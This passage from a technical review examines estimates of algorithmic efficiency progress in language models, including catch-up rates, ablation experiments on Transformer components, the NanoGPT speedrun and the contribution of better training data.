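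They also estimated k from all the models with known compute, regardless of family. The estimate of k rose to 0.22, and the rate of progress fell to between 2.7× and 3.5× a year. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so a line fitted through all of them attributes to compute some of the gains that came from better algorithms. Whitfill warned about this kind of error, which here roughly halves the estimated rate of progress. Following the models with the best q at each date, instead of those with the highest capability, raises the central estimate to 9×, with a range of 3× to 40×. That group leaves out models that became the most capable mainly because somebody spent a lot on them.

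Whitfill has since made an estimate of his own. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used a measure from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of software task that it completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. From 2019 to 2025 the longest horizon doubled about every seven months. By comparing sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, they found that the horizon grows roughly as compute to the power 0.45. Algorithmic progress is then what remains after a subtraction:

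growth of efficiency = growth of horizon / 0.45 − growth of training compute

where each growth rate is the yearly change in a natural logarithm. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold a year. Producing that growth with compute alone would require about 14 times more compute every year. If actual training compute grows about fourfold, a factor of about 3.5 is left for better algorithms and data. Whitfill and colleagues got the same 3.5× from their full calculation, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 2× to 37×.

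The researcher who suggested that the eight-month figure might be nine times too fast arrived at a similar figure by a method less exposed to his own objection. Even the lower end of his interval is far above 12 percent a year. This is not a replication, though, because the time horizon reflects post-training, which the 2024 paper left out, and gains from post-training could hide slower progress in pre-training. The exponent also comes from only two model families, whose largest models gained somewhat less from compute than a straight line would predict. If compute helps less at larger sizes, algorithms must have contributed more.

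### Following the cheapest model at each level

One can avoid most of these formulas by choosing a level of capability and recording the compute used by the first model to reach it and by each later model that reached it with less compute than any before. The slope of a line through these points, with compute on a logarithmic axis, directly measures catch-up progress, or how fast the compute needed to reach that level is falling.

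Ho and colleagues used the method to check their main estimate of 6×. Ten levels on their capability scale had enough models to fit a line, and the yearly reductions at those levels were 2, 2, 3, 5, 10, 10, 20, 40, 300 and 400 times. The median of 10× is compatible with the main estimate, but they considered the method less reliable and put it in an appendix.

Aaron Scher used the method for the main result of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI. He studied models from 2023 to 2025, taking compute estimates from Epoch AI and measuring capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. The median of his slopes is 16× a year, a halving time of 2.9 months. An average of their logarithms, with weights he chose by judgement,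 gives the title's 60×, a halving time of two months.

Scher's average of 60× depends heavily on one level, an index score of 45, where the compute requirement appeared to fall 30,000-fold a year. Ho singled out this result as ludicrously fast in the Epoch AI review. Without that level, and with Scher's other weights unchanged, the average drops to about 25×. The median stays close to 16×, so it is the better summary of his data.

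Extreme slopes like these come from having few models over a short time. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, and about a month later OpenAI released GPT-5, which performed about as well with roughly five times less training compute. A fivefold reduction every month would compound to 5¹², or about 244 million times a year. That rate is implausible because the two companies had been working in parallel, so OpenAI didn't find the whole improvement in the month between releases. xAI had used much more compute to reach similar performance. Ho and colleagues use the pair to warn about the method. When Scher included models with less certain compute estimates, Grok 4 among them, one of his slopes exceeded 10¹⁶ a year.

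Short time spans can also distort less obvious cases. Scher's line for a score of 45 covers only seven months, so a tenfold difference in compute becomes more than 50-fold when converted to a yearly rate. The method also tends to select models whose compute has been underestimated, because the model with the lowest recorded compute sets the line. An early version of Scher's analysis gave about 200× a year before he corrected the figures for a few models.

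Critics of the post suspected that the results depended on Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1, which may have needed enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient training. If so, later models of ordinary efficiency would look like large improvements. When Scher repeated the analysis without the two models, the weighted average fell from 57× to 44× and the median stayed at 16×, so they don't account for his result. However, the data omit many of the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google because the companies don't disclose their compute, and nobody knows how including them would change the trend lines.

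A comparison of two models from Alibaba's Qwen series gives a catch-up rate of about 40× a year. A smaller model, a version of Qwen3, came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and did better on most tests with about a tenth of the training compute. But it was a reasoning model, which writes out long chains of intermediate steps before it answers. It used so many more tokens that it cost more to run than the larger model, so part of the apparent saving in training was offset by higher spending on inference. Companies also train newer models on material that resembles the benchmarks, and they can distil small models from bigger ones. Scher counts distillation as legitimate catch-up progress, which is reasonable if the question is how soon others will be able to match today's best models. He expected an overall rate of 20× for the following year, with an 80 percent interval of 2× to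 200×.

### The missing series for post-training

Most of these estimates only partly account for post-training. Post-training raises the test scores, but the recorded compute is mainly from pre-training. This made little difference to the compute figures when post-training was a small fraction of the total. It matters more for models such as Grok 4, where reinforcement learning used a large amount of compute.

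According to the Epoch AI review, most of the individual techniques that Davidson and colleagues examined in 2023, before the first reasoning models, had compute-equivalent gains of between 5 and 30. The review also cites a 2025 analysis by Ho and Berg, which found that early reasoning models improved performance on GPQA (difficult science questions) and MATH (competition problems) by roughly as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would.

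None of these gains is a yearly rate. A one-time tenfold gain counts as 10× if assigned to a single year, but only 1.6× a year if spread over five. Estimating a trend would require data on how much less post-training compute later models needed for the same result over several years, and companies have published too little for that. One also cannot simply multiply the gains together, because Davidson and colleagues measured them on different tasks, and a technique may add little to a model that already uses a similar one.

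Ho and colleagues found that frontier capability began to grow faster at about the time reasoning models were in development. On their scale, it rose by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards. This is weak evidence that efficiency improved faster, because capability also grows with compute, and their method falsely detected an acceleration in 38 percent of tests on artificial data that had none. But if post-training did speed up efficiency gains, a rate fitted to data from 2012 to 2023 will be too low for the present.

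### From several estimates to one judgement

| Estimate | Stage of training | Method | Central value | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training | Scaling law with a time term | 3× a year | 1.5–64× (95%, updated data) |
| Ho and colleagues, main fit | Mostly pre-training | Effect of compute measured within families | 6× a year | 1–50× (across three families) |
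| Ho and colleagues, direct check | Mostly pre-training | Lines through the cheapest models | 10× a year | 2–400× (across ten levels) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Mostly pre-training, some post-training | Time horizon minus growth in compute | 3.5× a year | 2–37× (95%) |
| MIRI | Mostly pre-training, some post-training | Lines through the cheapest models | 16× (median) or 60× (weighted) a year | 2–200× (80%, around a personal expectation of 20×) |
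| Ho and Berg | Post-training | Lines through models on each test | About 10×, once | No yearly rate |
| Davidson and colleagues | Post-training | Rough calculations for each technique | 5–30× per technique | No yearly rate |

The fits that isolate the effect of compute give 3.5× and 6× a year, while the lines through the models that used the least compute give 10× or more. Part of the difference comes from noise, and part arises because the lines include every means of catching up. The studies' agreement that efficiency improves several-fold a year is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent, because nearly all of them draw on Epoch AI's compute estimates, they use many of the same benchmarks, and Ho worked on two of them. An error in the shared data would affect the results together.

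Published estimates of the rate of efficiency gains still differ by an order of magnitude, which is enough to change the results of forecasts that depend on it. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) modelled whether AI systems that do AI research could keep accelerating progress without additional chips or human researchers. This happened in 49 percent of his simulations overall, in none of the runs with the slowest fifth of efficiency rates, and in 85 percent of those with the fastest fifth. The efficiency rate contributed more to the uncertainty of his result than all the other inputs combined.

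In the February 2026 review for Epoch AI, Ho's own best guess is about 10× a year, counting all training compute, including post-training. His 80 percent interval is 2× to 50×, which corresponds to halving times between 12 months and about 2 months. He notes that different methods all suggest rapid progress. He also compares gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025, with GPT-3 from 2020. The two used about the same amount of training compute, but gpt-oss-20b does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, which implies an improvement of 2× to 5× a year. His guess is higher than this and most of the fits, presumably because the fits miss much of post-training.

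Ho's estimate of 10× a year is a judgement rather than the result of a calculation. He knows the evidence well and helped to produce some of it, and the interval reflects his uncertainty. He wrote that his numbers might change from day to day. He also found the implications hard to believe. At 10× a year, efficiency would have risen a million-fold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the end of 2024, yet the two designs have a great deal in common. Ho suspects that better training data account for much of the gain, and that a few design changes became far more valuable as training runs grew.

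## Training experiments that take algorithms apart

Researchers can test Ho's suspicion by training models. If two models learn from the same text and differ in only one part of their design, that part explains any difference in the compute they need to reach a given loss. Gundlach and colleagues did this for well-known innovations from 2012 to 2023, the period for which the fit to the catalogue implies a 22,000-fold gain. On small models, they could account for a gain of less than 100-fold. They argue that most of the rest comes from two innovations whose benefit grows with the size of the training run, but that conclusion depends on a long extrapolation.

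### Replacing one part at a time

An ablation is an experiment that removes or replaces one part of a system to see how much worse the system gets. Gundlach and colleagues swapped single modern parts of a transformer with 3.6 million parameters for older ones. They tuned the learning rate for each variant and measured how much compute it took to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest loss that every variant could reach.

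| Modern part | Older part | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each layer's main step | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87× |
| AdamW, a rule for adjusting the weights | SGD, a simpler rule | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding of each token's position | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU, the function each unit applies to its input | GeLU | 1.17× |
| RMSNorm, a simpler way to rescale | LayerNorm | 1.09× |
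| Lowering the learning rate along a cosine curve | Other common schedules | under 1.05× |

None of these changes doubled efficiency, and they were worth even less in combination. Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro Transformer" that had older versions of four parts at once. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern design should be 3.55 times as efficient, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. They also compared it with the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, a leading design for language before the transformer. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory forward, while a transformer compares all the tokens in a passage with one another at once. Here multiplication predicts a gain of 21.7×, and the measured gain was 7.9×. (The size of the shortfall depends on the method. These measurements come from curves fitted to many runs, and individual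 runs give 2.7× and 5.9× instead.)

They explain this with an analogy to cars. A Model T engine might perform worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the rest of the modern car doesn't suit it. Anyone who tests old parts one by one in a modern design will therefore overestimate how much each replacement contributed. The same caution applies to any total calculated by multiplying separately measured gains.

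Gundlach and colleagues took rough figures from the literature for three innovations that are hard to test on small models: 2× for mixture of experts (a design that uses only a few of its many sub-networks for each token), about 1.6× for better ways of splitting text into tokens, and 3× for better datasets. Multiplied by the measured 7.9×, these give about 76×, which is still smaller than the estimate from the catalogue by a factor of 290.

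### How a gain can grow with compute

All of those figures describe very small models. To find out what happens as models grow, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs, Retro Transformers and modern Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. They used the same web text and tokenizer for every model and tuned the learning rate separately for each design. They then subtracted a floor of 1.9 from the losses and fitted a scaling law to what remained.

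Suppose the loss above the floor is a₁ × C^(−b₁) for the old method and a₂ × C^(−b₂) for the new one. The new method with compute C′ matches the old method with compute C when

a₂ × C′^(−b₂) = a₁ × C^(−b₁)

Solving for C′ gives

C′ = (a₂/a₁)^(1/b₂) × C^(b₁/b₂)

and the compute-equivalent gain is therefore

C/C′ = (a₁/a₂)^(1/b₂) × C^(1 − b₁/b₂)

If the two exponents are equal, C drops out and the gain is the same at every scale, so the two curves are parallel lines on logarithmic axes. If b₂ is larger than b₁, the new method's line is steeper and the gain grows with compute as long as both scaling laws hold.

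| Design | Coefficient a | Exponent b |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| Retro Transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Modern Transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |

With these constants, the modern Transformer's gain over the LSTM is about 0.00024 × C^0.28, where C is the LSTM's compute in FLOP. The gain is 7× at 10¹⁶ FLOP, 49× at 10¹⁹ and about 340× at 10²². It nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute, even though neither design changes.

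The two Transformers have nearly the same exponent, and Gundlach and colleagues treat the difference as negligible. This suggests that improvements to the Transformer after 2017 help small and large models about equally. The choice between AdamW and SGD also made little difference to the exponent, though training with SGD was less stable.

### The extrapolated total for 2023

A gain can also depend on scale without any change of exponent. Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to use most of any extra compute for larger models, with the number of parameters growing as C^0.73 and the number of tokens only as C^0.27. Hoffmann and colleagues later found that the two should grow about equally. The two rules perform similarly at the small budgets that Kaplan and colleagues tested. But at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, the older rule produces a model about nine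 times too large, trained on about a ninth of the text it should have had. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that switching to the newer rule gives a 3.7× efficiency gain at that budget.

They then combined everything into an estimate for 2023:

| Source of gain | Factor at 2023 budgets | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, sized by the older rule | 352× | 72% |
| Rebalancing model size and data | 3.7× | 16% |
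| Everything else, including mixture of experts | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

Because the factors multiply, each one's share of the total is measured in logarithms. By that measure, the two innovations that depend on scale contributed 88 percent. A gain of 3,360× from 2012 to 2023 averages about 2.1× a year, compared with 2.83× for the catalogue's eight-month halving time. Gundlach and colleagues think the remaining 6.5-fold gap could come from better data, better tokenizers, many small innovations they did not test, or an error in their exponents.

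The 2023 figures seem to start from the new model's budget instead of the old one's, and so to measure how much compute an LSTM would have needed to match a Transformer that used 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. The exponent in the formula then becomes b₂/b₁ − 1, and the constants in the table give the Retro Transformer a gain of about 1,400×. This is close to the 1,309× that Gundlach and colleagues report for their two scale-dependent innovations together. If the LSTM has the 1.3 × 10²² FLOP instead, the gain is only about 230×. Both numbers are correct for their starting budgets, so a scale-dependent gain means little unless one knows which model's budget it refers to.

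Developers using little compute benefited much less. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, algorithms may have improved efficiency only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from ten years of Moore's law.

### Progress relative to what?

Because efficiency gains can depend on scale, the yearly rate of progress depends on the reference method. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of Transformers that have the same design, including mixture of experts, and differ only in their training budgets, which grow over time. Compared with LSTMs, their efficiency rises by 63 percent a year, because the gap between the two scaling curves widens as budgets grow. But they are always twice as efficient as ordinary dense Transformers, which use all their parameters for every token, so the growth rate relative to those is 0 percent.

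The 63 percent is a real advantage over LSTMs, but hardly anyone would still use an LSTM for a large language model. The figure would mislead a forecaster who multiplied next year's compute by 1.63 and then read the expected performance off a Transformer's scaling curve. It is measured in LSTM compute, and the same multiple of compute improves an LSTM less than a Transformer. Ten times as much compute reduces an LSTM's loss above the floor by about 14 percent, and a Transformer's by about 19 percent.

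Steven Byrnes, who wrote *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, believes that the eight-month halving time mostly reflects efficiency gains that grow with compute. Suppose the Transformer was N times as efficient as the LSTM at 2018 budgets and 10N times as efficient at 2025 budgets. He thinks the fit to the catalogue would show an extra tenfold gain between those years even if nobody had improved the algorithms. A commenter on the post doubted this because the catalogue includes models of many sizes from the years after 2018. If newer models were no better than older ones with the same compute, the fit should find no progress.

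That objection does not settle the matter, because dates and budgets are correlated: the largest models tend to be the newest. The preferred formula assigns the same exponents to every design, so it cannot represent a Transformer whose loss falls faster with compute than an LSTM's. Some of that difference could appear in the time trend instead. How much is unclear, because versions with changing exponents fitted the catalogue almost as well.

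### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The largest models in the experiment used roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the total for 2023 extrapolates the curves by about five orders of magnitude. Ho calls this extrapolation heroic in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which also contains his own estimate of 10× a year. He accepts that some designs scale better than others and that this helps explain the fast measured rates. But he worries that the strength of the effect may change with scale, in which case experiments on tiny models cannot measure its size in frontier models.

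Small errors in the exponents change the total greatly over such a long extrapolation. The exponents of the LSTM and the modern Transformer differ by 0.026. Gundlach and colleagues varied this gap by a quarter in each direction while keeping the measured losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, and the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. When they kept the coefficient fixed instead, the total ranged from 17× to 2.16 million×. The wider range is less informative because it includes curves that miss the measured losses, but even the narrower one spans nearly two orders of magnitude. The total also differs between versions of the paper. Ho reviewed a version that gave more than 20,000× at 10²³ FLOP, a larger budget than the current version uses. Gundlach and colleagues' 2026 ICML conference abstract gives 6,930×.

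Poor tuning of the LSTMs is a more serious danger than statistical uncertainty in the fitted exponents, which is at most 0.001. Gundlach and colleagues found that LSTMs with one layer did better than those with two, and they dropped a standard technique against overfitting because it made results worse. But few people have studied how to scale LSTMs, and the right settings for Transformers took years to find. SGD, too, long seemed much worse than AdamW for training Transformers, until a 2025 study found settings that nearly closed the gap. If better settings made the LSTM's curve steeper, the extrapolated gain would shrink.

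The extrapolation puts the Transformer's advantage at about 77× at 2017 compute budgets. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) estimated 20× to 50× from published results for larger models, translation systems of about that period. This gives some support to the order of magnitude, though some of the rival systems were not LSTMs, and the 50× figure comes from a comparison with several models working together, which inflates the rival's compute. Earlier experiments disagree about whether architecture changes the exponent. One on speech found a steeper curve for Transformers than for LSTMs, while others on different tasks found little difference between architectures.

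The training passages were also only 128 tokens long, so the experiment could not measure improvements that help models use long documents. It didn't compare datasets or include post-training, and it covered innovations only up to 2023.

### A second experiment, at two sizes

Sanderson and colleagues tested fewer techniques on larger models. They trained versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps each. For each technique, they recorded how many steps the modified model needed to reach the unmodified model's final loss. They hypothesized that "compute-independent" techniques help at every scale, while "compute-dependent" ones help little or even do harm until models are large.

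| Technique | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| FlashAttention | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| All three together | 3.48× | 1.80× |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | 0.52× | 0.96× |

Multi-query attention lets parts of the model share stored information, mainly to save memory when the model runs. Sparse attention compares each token with only some of the earlier ones. Both did less harm in the larger model, as Sanderson and colleagues had expected. But the gain from the three supposedly compute-independent techniques fell by nearly half when the model's size roughly doubled. Two sizes are too few to show whether that decline would continue. The techniques' separate gains multiply almost exactly to the combined gains of 3.65× in the smaller model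 and 1.92× in the larger, whereas Gundlach and colleagues found a large shortfall.

Sanderson and colleagues report a gain of 0.96 for sparse attention in the larger model, which is also hard to reconcile with their method. By their definition, a technique that reaches the target loss within the allotted steps has a gain of at least one, and sparse attention brought the model to a loss of 3.418, well below the unmodified model's 3.542. The evidence for compute dependence in this experiment is therefore weaker than it appears in the table. The runs were also short compared with the roughly 600,000 steps the full-size model needs to finish learning.

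Gains estimated from published results can be uncertain. Sanderson and colleagues credit mixture of experts with a gain of 7× to 11×, while Gundlach and colleagues credit it with only 2×. The 11× figure is the chip-hours used to train the largest version of Llama 3.1 divided by those used to train DeepSeek-V3. Sanderson and colleagues acknowledge that this ratio cannot isolate the effect of mixture of experts, because the two models used different chips and differ in many other parts of their design.

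Co-author Josephson writes in the summary *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the techniques which most improve large models also take the most compute to find and validate. Ho cites a similar remark by Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, that many innovations look good at small scale but disappoint at large scale. Promising results on small models therefore need to be tested on larger ones, which takes more compute.

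### A public race to train the same model

The NanoGPT speedrun is an open contest that records algorithmic progress as it happens. Contestants race to train a neural network to a loss of 3.28 or lower on FineWeb, a public collection of web text, using eight Nvidia H100 chips, according to Ecosyste.ms' *modded-nanogpt*, a copy of the contest's documentation. In 2024, the researcher Andrej Karpathy reached the same loss in 45 minutes when he reproduced the smallest GPT-2. Contestants may change the network's design and the training procedure. Because the text, chips and target stay the same, faster times cannot come from cheaper hardware or better datasets.

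From May 2024 to March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a 31-fold improvement, or about 6.5× a year (METR, 2026). *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) spreads almost the same total over the seven years since the original GPT-2 and gets only 1.6× a year. It uses the longer period because the contest started from a 2019 design. Contestants could adopt techniques that others had published since then, so the 22-month rate overstates the pace of discovery. But some important ideas came out of the contest itself, such as the Muon optimizer, a newer rule for adjusting the weights, and the seven-year average understates how quickly those were found.

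Gundlach points out that 1.6× a year almost equals the 1.58× that his earlier experiments imply for models with about 10¹⁸ FLOP. The agreement is partly luck, because the earlier figure covers 2012 to 2023 and includes the invention of the Transformer, while the contest began with a Transformer. For the years both cover, 2019 to 2023, the experiments imply a total gain of 2.85×, but the contest's rate implies 6.77×. He suggests that the contest's gains include tricks that suit this one benchmark, and that his experiments probably missed some real innovations.

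The contest also shows how hard it is to tell when improvements have run out. The record reached three minutes in January 2025 and then hardly moved until July. In the next three months it fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, an account by a contestant responsible for most of those changes. The contestant doesn't work in AI and had been studying language models for about six months in their spare time. Some of the ideas were general, such as starting each training passage at the beginning of a document so that the model doesn't train on text without its context. Others were specific to the hardware. For example, training was noticeably faster with 56 or 72 of a certain kind of parameter than with 64. The contestant doesn't fully understand why, but tentatively guesses that it has to do with how the chips read memory.

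Gundlach found no technique in the contest whose value clearly grows with scale. The gains look similar for models with 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, though slightly larger for the smaller models. The contest's founder, Keller Jordan, has said that some of the tricks are unlikely to work on larger models. This would be expected, because the contest rewards speed on a single small model, so an idea that helps only in large training runs would never set a record.

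Another track of the contest counts training steps instead of minutes and allows changes only to the optimizer and a few related settings. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two AI coding agents worked on this track for two weeks. They used 14,000 chip-hours on about 10,000 training runs and lowered the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930, or 2 percent. In later trials listed in Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, the best agent needed 2,726 steps, 9 percent fewer than the human record. As with the architecture search behind EfficientNet, the reported gain excludes the computation used to find it.

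### Fewer operations or faster ones?

A contest scored on training time rewards both using fewer FLOP and processing each one faster. Engineers can speed up processing by writing more efficient code for the chip, storing numbers with fewer digits or reducing the time chips spend waiting for one another. Sanderson and colleagues measured how much time FlashAttention saves by making processing faster. With it, their smaller model finished training in 83 minutes instead of 106, and the larger one in 320 instead of 484, with essentially no change in the number of steps needed.

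For the speedrun as a whole, Gundlach had AI models estimate the FLOP behind each record from its code and logs. Nearly all the speed-up came from using fewer FLOP, and faster processing contributed a factor of only about 1.1. He also had the AI model Claude assign each record to a category, and architecture changes contributed most. Both steps involve judgement, since many records combine several changes and he made only spot checks.

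The contestant's account suggests a larger role for engineering, at least in 2025. It lists 16 changes and the approximate time each one saved, 28 seconds in total. The changes labelled as engineering saved 9 seconds. Two changes labelled as machine learning also work mainly by speeding up processing. One stores numbers less precisely, and the other makes the chips exchange certain data half as often. Counting these two as engineering raises its share to 13.5 seconds, nearly half the total. Saving 9 to 13.5 seconds on a run of 140 seconds is a gain of 1.06× to 1.10×, about as much as Gundlach finds for the entire contest. One explanation that fits both sources is that new designs often use the chip less efficiently at first, and engineers then recover the lost speed.

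The factor is also small because the comparison starts from Karpathy's 2024 code, which already included FlashAttention and other standard optimisations. To look for earlier gains, Gundlach compared the cost of training the largest GPT-2 in 2019 and in 2024. It fell from $43,000–50,000 to $672. Hardware had become ten times cheaper per FLOP and the 2024 run used a third of the FLOP, which leaves a factor of 2.1 to 2.5 for faster processing. He warns that the inputs are uncertain enough for the true factor to be negligible or considerably larger.

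Large training runs show no strong upward trend in the share of their chips' rated speed that they achieve. A commenter on Byrnes's post, who wrote with help from an AI model, collected figures from published runs. The share was 30 percent for a run on a single chip in 2019, 46 percent for Google's PaLM in 2022, between 38 and 55 percent for two large runs in 2024, and 39 percent for Llama 4 in 2025. Engineers worked hard throughout, but much of their effort went into keeping ever larger groups of chips busy.

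*Speedrunning Tabular Foundation Model Pretraining* describes a contest to train a different kind of model, one that learns from artificial tables of data how to make predictions about real ones. The record time fell from 74.32 minutes to 0.92, an 81-fold gain. Most of the gain came from needing less data, as the fastest run used 22 times fewer artificial datasets. It also processed each dataset about 3.7 times faster, through a combination of faster code and designs that need less computation.

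### What should count as algorithmic progress?

Byrnes argues that people use "algorithmic progress" for several things that grow in different ways. One is improvement to the core learning algorithm, such as the architecture and the optimizer. He guesses that these improvements, excluding the Transformer itself, have raised training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30 percent a year, which is far slower than the rates people usually quote. He puts hardware-specific optimisation in a separate category because it has a ceiling. A chip cannot exceed 100 percent of its rated speed, and a stored number cannot take up less than one bit. Optimising a careless first version might bring a 20-fold gain, but the same kind of work will not bring another.

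Byrnes's remaining categories are better data, techniques that let models handle long documents, and changes that he thinks are not well described as efficiency gains, such as training models to reason or follow instructions. To check his account, he considered nanochat, a small model by Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. It cost $73 to train, about 600 times less than GPT-2 cost seven years earlier. Byrnes divides this into 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from the learning algorithm, 2.5× from optimisation and 8× from better data. He chose these factors to multiply to 600, so they show that his account is possible but are not independent evidence for it.

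One commenter on his classification argued that post-training belongs under efficiency, because it allows a small model to match a larger one that has not had it. That is right under the definition of compute-equivalent gain if the larger model can reach the same performance. Another commenter listed more than a dozen techniques in recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested. Gundlach replied that they fall outside the period his paper covers. This answers the criticism, but it also means that the paper cannot show whether progress on the core algorithm has sped up since 2023.

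In a review published about two weeks after Byrnes revised his post, Ho agrees that the usual estimates are misleading. But he still counts gains from better data and from using old inventions at larger scale as software progress, and he doesn't lower his estimate to Byrnes's 30 percent. This broader definition is the relevant one for estimating how much compute a given capability will require. It becomes misleading when a forecast treats the rate of software progress as independent of the growth in compute, as nearly all the catalogue estimates do.

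Scale dependence cannot be the whole explanation either. Ho observes that AI capabilities improved in the year before his review without much growth in training compute. Gains from using the Transformer at increasing scale should have slowed that year. He thinks better data explain the improvement more easily, although better data could also make a model's scaling curve steeper.

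## How much of the gain comes from better data

By the 6ND rule, training a language model on a page of spam takes as much computation as training it on an equally long page from a good textbook. If half of a corpus (a body of training text) does nothing for some capability, leaving it out halves the compute needed to reach that capability. The experiments on architectures could not detect this saving, because the researchers trained every model in a comparison on the same text. Testing Ho's guess that better data explain much of the recent progress requires training the same model on different texts.

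### What a better corpus is worth

Most training text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) extracted 240 trillion tokens from this archive and compared many ways of turning them into a training set. It used the same design and training procedure for every model of a given size, so that only the text differed. Its main score averages 22 tests of knowledge and reasoning, scaled so that guessing earns 0 and perfect answers earn 100.

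| Choice | Parameters | Weaker option | Stronger option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting text from web pages | 1.4 billion | Common Crawl's own extraction: 20.7 | A dedicated extraction program: 24.5 |
| Filtering for quality | 1.4 billion | Simple rules only: 27.5 | Rules plus a trained classifier: 30.2 |
| Examples of good text for the classifier | 6.9 billion | Pages from OpenWebText2: 34.7 | Answers to instructions and simple explanations: 41.0 |
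| Share of documents kept | 6.9 billion | Best 20 percent: 38.7 | Best 10 percent: 41.0 |
| Mixing books, Wikipedia and code into C4, an older web corpus | 1.4 billion | Without: 23.7 | With: 25.9 |
| Mixing the same sources into the best filtered corpus | 1.4 billion | With: 29.9 | Without: 31.1 |

The best filter Li and colleagues tested was a simple program that looks at words and pairs of words. It beat a method that asked a language model whether each document was helpful. The choice of documents given to the program as examples of good text mattered more, and human judgements of quality were of little use in making that choice. Deduplication, the removal of repeated passages, keeps a model from using computation to memorise them. The researchers tried two deduplication methods and found almost no difference in the results.

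These scores can be converted into a compute-equivalent gain when a model trained on less text matches one trained on more. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 140 billion tokens of the new corpus beat the same kind of model trained on 280 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, another carefully filtered corpus from 2024, on all three of the paper's summary measures. Switching between two good corpora from the same year was therefore equivalent to more than doubling the training compute.

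The paper's better-known claim is that its largest model performed about as well as Meta's Llama 3 8B with 6.6 times less compute. This comparison is less controlled, because Meta trained its model on almost 1,900 tokens per parameter, compared with about 370 for the new one, and training for that long adds little performance per FLOP. Li and colleagues also report beating Llama 2 by five points on MMLU with 7 times less compute, but Llama 2 was still slightly ahead on the average of all 53 of their tests. Later corpora have built on these methods, so the scores are no longer the best available.

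### Why catalogues count data as algorithms

A catalogue of models lists how many tokens each model processed but not the quality of the text. Better text and better algorithms therefore both appear as growth in "effective data" in the formula behind the eight-month halving time. Ho and colleagues' later method cannot separate the two either, because both change from one model family to the next.

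Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in August 2025 that forecasters should treat data as a third factor alongside compute and algorithms, because most of what they call algorithmic progress comes from better data. His main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which performs far better than Llama 2 even though he considers their architectures and training setups practically identical. He also cites the small Phi models, which have improved substantially at a fixed size, and the revenue of the data-labelling companies Scale AI and Surge AI, around $1 billion each.

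The Qwen3 example only partly supports his argument because, as he notes, Qwen3's dataset is also bigger, and training on more tokens takes more compute. He acknowledges that he has no detailed evidence and is relying on experience.

By better data, Millidge mostly means data closer to the tasks that developers test. He compares the result to the Flynn effect, the rise in human IQ scores over generations. Newer models were trained on huge numbers of artificial mathematics, coding and multiple-choice questions, while Llama 2 was trained mostly on random web pages and probably retains more obscure material, such as forum posts from 2008. If he is right, part of the measured efficiency gain is specialisation. That is still useful where people want those skills, but one should not expect the same gain on a task for which nobody has prepared data.

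Training on multiple-choice questions matters less for estimates based on loss, because it does little to help a model predict Wikipedia, which is what much of the eight-month estimate measures. Gundlach and colleagues also measured loss, and they left the published estimate for better data, at most 3×, out of their total because they considered it too uncertain. Better data could have a small effect on loss and a much larger one on test scores. In the Epoch AI review, Ho isn't convinced that better data can account for all of the progress, because some studies tried to exclude distilled models and models trained on synthetic data (text that other models wrote) and still found that progress was very fast.

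### Seven recipes crossed with seven corpora

Millidge suggested training an architecture from 2022 and one from 2025 on data from each year, with the same compute, to see where the gain comes from. He strongly expected the data to matter more. In September 2026, Patel and Han published a larger version of this experiment. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public training recipe, meaning everything except the text, including the architecture, the optimizer and the learning-rate schedule. The recipes began with GPT-2 and ended with OLMo-2. They also chose one public corpus for each year, from OpenWebText, which contains pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, a heavily filtered selection from the wider web.

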